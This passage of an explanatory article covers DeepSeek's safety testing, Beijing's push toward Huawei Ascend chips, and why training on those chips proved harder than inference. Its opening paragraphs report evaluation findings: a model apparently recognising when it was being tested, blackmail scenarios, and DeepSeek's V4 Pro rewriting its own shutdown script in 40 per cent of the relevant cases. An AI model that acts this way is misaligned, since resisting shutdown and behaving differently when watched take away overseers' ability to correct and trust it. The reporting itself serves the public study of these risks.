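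V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and dangerous tools. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being evaluated, so it might behave differently in normal use. None of the results Reuters described concerns Chinese politics, and a company could pass every political test in the standard without discovering any of them.

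Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came closer to testing for dangerous misuse. DeepSeek paid for the assessment of its larger model but, according to Concordia, did not review or veto the findings. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that the tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In 40 per cent of the relevant cases tested without added safeguards, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down. Two groups, one working for DeepSeek and one independent, thus found similar behaviour in two of the company's models. Concordia published its report in late November, more than three months after DeepSeek released the model for anyone to download.

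According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results published by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

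## How Beijing pressed AI companies to use Chinese chips

Liang Wenfeng met China's premier, Li Qiang, on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Li had invited experts and business leaders to comment on the government's draft annual work report. On 17 February, Liang attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and the heads of private companies, including Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei. Between the two meetings, DeepSeek became one of the best-known companies in China.

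The attention reportedly led to restrictions. In March 2025 The Information, citing unnamed people, reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely, that High-Flyer was holding their passports, and that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

After DeepSeek released R1, officials also encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to three people who spoke to the Financial Times that August.

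### Li Qiang's speech in Shanghai

McMorrow's part in this story was a Financial Times report, written with William Langley and Olcott, on Li Qiang's speech opening the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Li proposed a global body for AI cooperation and called chip supply a bottleneck. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published a plan to spread American AI technology among its allies.

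The Chinese government called the proposed body the World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Xi promoted it himself that November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea.

Premier Li's remark that chips were scarce is better evidence than most of what follows, because he made it in public. It is also a little awkward for Beijing, because within weeks officials were discouraging companies from buying some of the chips they could get.

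### Steering buyers away from Nvidia

Washington had just allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had security flaws that would let someone track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors.

In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing was demanding that technology companies justify their H20 orders. Bloomberg reported that officials had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, especially for government work. Reuters reported that officials had asked Tencent and ByteDance why they could not buy from Chinese suppliers, but had not ordered them to stop buying the H20.

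The reports differ more on Beijing's reasons. The Financial Times presented the demand as a way to promote chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) attributed the warning to concerns about security and quality. Fortune's *China DeepSeek releases open source V3.1 model to rival OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) linked it to US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's televised remark that America did not sell China even its "third-best" chips.

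Officials had reportedly been pushing DeepSeek towards Ascend for months, so Lutnick's remark may explain the timing of the policy but not all of it. Beijing could have had both security and industrial motives, and if it wanted to help Huawei, it had good reason to emphasise security in public.

The pressure became a directive in September, when the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China (Wu, Leng and Bradshaw, *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips*, 2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The Financial Times also reported that regulators had compared Chinese chips with the Nvidia products still allowed under US rules and concluded that the Chinese chips were at least as good.

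The first version of the story overstated the order by describing it as covering all of Nvidia's AI chips. The newspaper later removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Later the same day, Bloomberg confirmed the order from its own sources in *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), but described it as applying to the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that buyers can repurpose for AI.

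Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he was disappointed. In August, the company had argued against US controls, warning that "surrendering entire markets" would hurt American economic and national security.

### How the labs got their computing power

Chinese companies had several ways around the shortage, including buying chips early. DeepSeek had High-Flyer's A100s, and larger companies ordered H20s in bulk before Washington blocked the chip in April 2025.

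Companies could also rent chips abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where foreign owners could legally install Nvidia chips that they could not have shipped to China. According to the same report, DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China on its stockpile of Nvidia chips.

In late 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data centres that were to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation reported in Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. Nobody had explained where the chips would come from, and planning documents can't show that they arrived. US officials have long accused DeepSeek of using smuggled chips or obtaining access through front companies in countries such as Malaysia. DeepSeek has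 acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not commented on whether they were under export bans, Baptista and Wang reported for Reuters in April 2026.

Companies also used Nvidia chips for training and Chinese chips for inference. Before V4's release, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's newest chips, according to five sources cited by The Information and relayed in Particle News' *DeepSeek’s Next AI Model to Run on Huawei Chips*.

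### The failed training run

The Financial Times's best-known story about this division of labour is *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 14 August 2025). It reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the expected successor to R1, on Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei so that the finished model could run on Ascend.

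Three people told the Financial Times about the official encouragement and the return to Nvidia, and two described the visiting engineers. Only one said the chip problems were the main reason R2 had missed its planned May launch. Another said labelling the training data had also taken longer than expected. The sources said Liang was dissatisfied with R2's progress and wanted more time. DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond to the newspaper.

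The Financial Times headline, reproduced in SemiWiki's *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips*, attributed the delay to the chips alone. There is better evidence that the run failed than that the chips alone caused the delay.

### Why training is harder on Ascend

Industry insiders told Olcott and Wu that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's and had slower chip-to-chip connections and inferior software. The article does not specify which of these weaknesses caused DeepSeek's failure, but all three cause more problems in training than in inference.

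Suppose each chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or a little under six years. A cluster of 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used to train V3, would have a failure about once a day. If the chips failed five times as often, it would have one about every five hours. After each failure, the training run may have to restart from its last saved copy. A group of 16 of these less reliable chips answering users' questions would have a failure about every 26 days, and other servers could take over its work.

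Training is fragile because every step depends on the one before. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical paper on the model of that name, reports that the larger version, V4-Pro, was trained on 33 trillion tokens, with at most 94.4 million in each update of the parameters. That means at least about 350,000 updates, and the chips have to combine their results for each one. Generating text is much easier to resume. DeepSeek's system saves each new token as the model produces it, so after a fatal hardware error the server can reload the text and continue.

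Slow links leave chips waiting for data. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model whose sub-networks, called experts, sit on different chips, so the data for each token must travel to the right chips and back. DeepSeek's engineers hide the delay by sending the data for one group of experts while the chips compute another. They calculated that this works if a chip has one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion calculations per second. A chip doing 800 trillion calculations per second would need about 130 gigabytes per second.

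Inference on a large model involves this traffic too, but training adds more because the chips must also exchange adjustments to the parameters. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so at two bytes each, one full set of adjustments is 3.2 terabytes.

Part of the software gap is that training requires more code than inference. Inference only runs the model forwards, while training also works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, so engineers need fast, accurate routines for both directions. Nvidia's CUDA has had many more years of use than CANN, Huawei's equivalent.

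Poor software also makes faults harder to find. DeepSeek had "notable instability challenges" in training V4, with sudden jumps in the model's error. Going back to an earlier copy of the model helped only temporarily. The engineers eventually linked the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers and found two fixes, although they could not fully explain why they worked. They had written their routines to give identical results every time, which makes it easier to tell a design problem from a hardware fault. Finding the cause would probably take much longer on unfamiliar chips with immature software.

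### Which chips trained V4?

A week after the R2 story, DeepSeek released V3.1 and said the model's number format, which uses eight bits per number to save memory, suited "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips". Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, did not directly support this format, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. So DeepSeek was preparing for future Chinese hardware, which fits the report that it was still working with Huawei. The announcement is not evidence that DeepSeek trained V3.1 on Chinese chips.

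DeepSeek released V4, its next major model, in April 2026. It gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to the model, reversing its usual practice. Huawei then announced that V4 would run on its whole range of large Ascend systems. News reports differed on which chips DeepSeek had used to train the model.

| Source | Chips used to train V4 |
|---|---|
| Fortune | Ascend, according to DeepSeek |
| Tom's Hardware | Ascend |
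| Huawei, quoted by Reuters | Ascend for part of the smaller V4-Flash |
| Reuters | DeepSeek did not disclose them |
| A US official, quoted by Reuters | Nvidia's most advanced chips |

The Fortune claim comes from Gordon (2026), *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* went further, reporting that V4 avoided the Nvidia supply chain "entirely". Huawei itself claimed much less, as Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters. The US official's claim appears in *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

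The V4 paper does not support Fortune's claim. Its description of the training set-up gives the number of tokens and the learning rates but names no chip. The paper mentions Ascend in a passage about a scheme for hiding communication delays, which DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The scheme made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong alternative. A reader could easily mistake this passage for a statement about training.

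Other details in the paper suggest that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips. DeepSeek calls Huawei's chips "NPUs" and Nvidia's "GPUs", and says its own post-training system runs on a "GPU cluster". (Post-training is the later, shorter stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant.) The training routines are written around "SMs", the processing blocks of an Nvidia chip. DeepSeek most likely did most of the training on Nvidia chips, though engineers sometimes use "GPU" loosely, and none of this rules out Huawei's claim about part of V4-Flash.

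Other teams have since post-trained V4 on Ascend chips. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a group including Huawei had post-trained all of V4-Pro's parameters on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper on post-training the V4 family, followed in July. Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had told Olcott and Wu that it was "a matter of time" before Huawei's chips could train leading models. These projects are progress toward that, but they started from a model DeepSeek had already trained.

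### 160,000 Huawei chips

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. It intended to use them for inference and had no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Huawei, however, had designed and promoted the 950DT for training.

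Bloomberg's sources added that DeepSeek had tried to train earlier models on Huawei chips but still relied on Nvidia for training, as Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* also noted. This is the best support so far for Olcott and Wu's story because it comes from another newsroom a year later and describes the same split between training and inference. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the two newsrooms spoke to different people, and the detail about Huawei engineers at DeepSeek's office still comes only from the original sources.

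The planned data centre may begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Huawei may struggle to fill the order. One of Bloomberg's sources said a shortage of parts such as high-end memory would limit Huawei's 950DT output to hundreds of thousands in 2026, according to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian version of the report, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*. With other customers waiting, delivery could take more than a year, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push*.

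### Did US controls slow Chinese labs or help Huawei?

People who think the controls worked can point to DeepSeek's own statements. When it released V4, the company said that "constraints in high-end compute capacity" limited its V4-Pro service. It charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro and $0.28 for V4-Flash, about a twelfth as much. It said the Pro price could fall sharply once Huawei delivered more of its new systems. The R2 episode also fits this view, because a company with unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips would have had little reason to spend months trying to train on Ascend.

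Critics of the controls answer that scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient and gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro uses 27 per cent as much computation per new token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much memory for earlier tokens. Huang said a week before the launch that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei first. He has a commercial interest in selling chips, but his argument does not depend on it, because engineers who adapt a popular model to Ascend also improve Huawei's software for the next customer.

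The efficiency argument is the weaker part of this case, because any lab saves money when inference is cheaper, with or without export controls, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have designed with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's estimate that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the leading American models by three to six months doesn't settle the question either, since supporters of the controls can cite the gap as a success and critics can point out how small it is.

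The argument about substitution is stronger, but Washington was only partly responsible for the shift to Chinese chips, because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 even when US rules allowed it. The Trump administration approved sales of the H200 in January 2026, according to CP24's *DeepSeek previews new AI model adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026), but Nvidia still faced a difficult return to the Chinese market, so looser US rules would not have restored all of its sales.

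The two effects can happen at once in different parts of the business. Huawei has gained most in inference, where its chips are good enough and DeepSeek wants more of them than it can get. In training, DeepSeek kept using Nvidia chips even after officials had urged it to switch and Huawei had sent engineers to help. That is fairly good evidence that Chinese labs still needed access to Nvidia chips and that limits on it hurt them.
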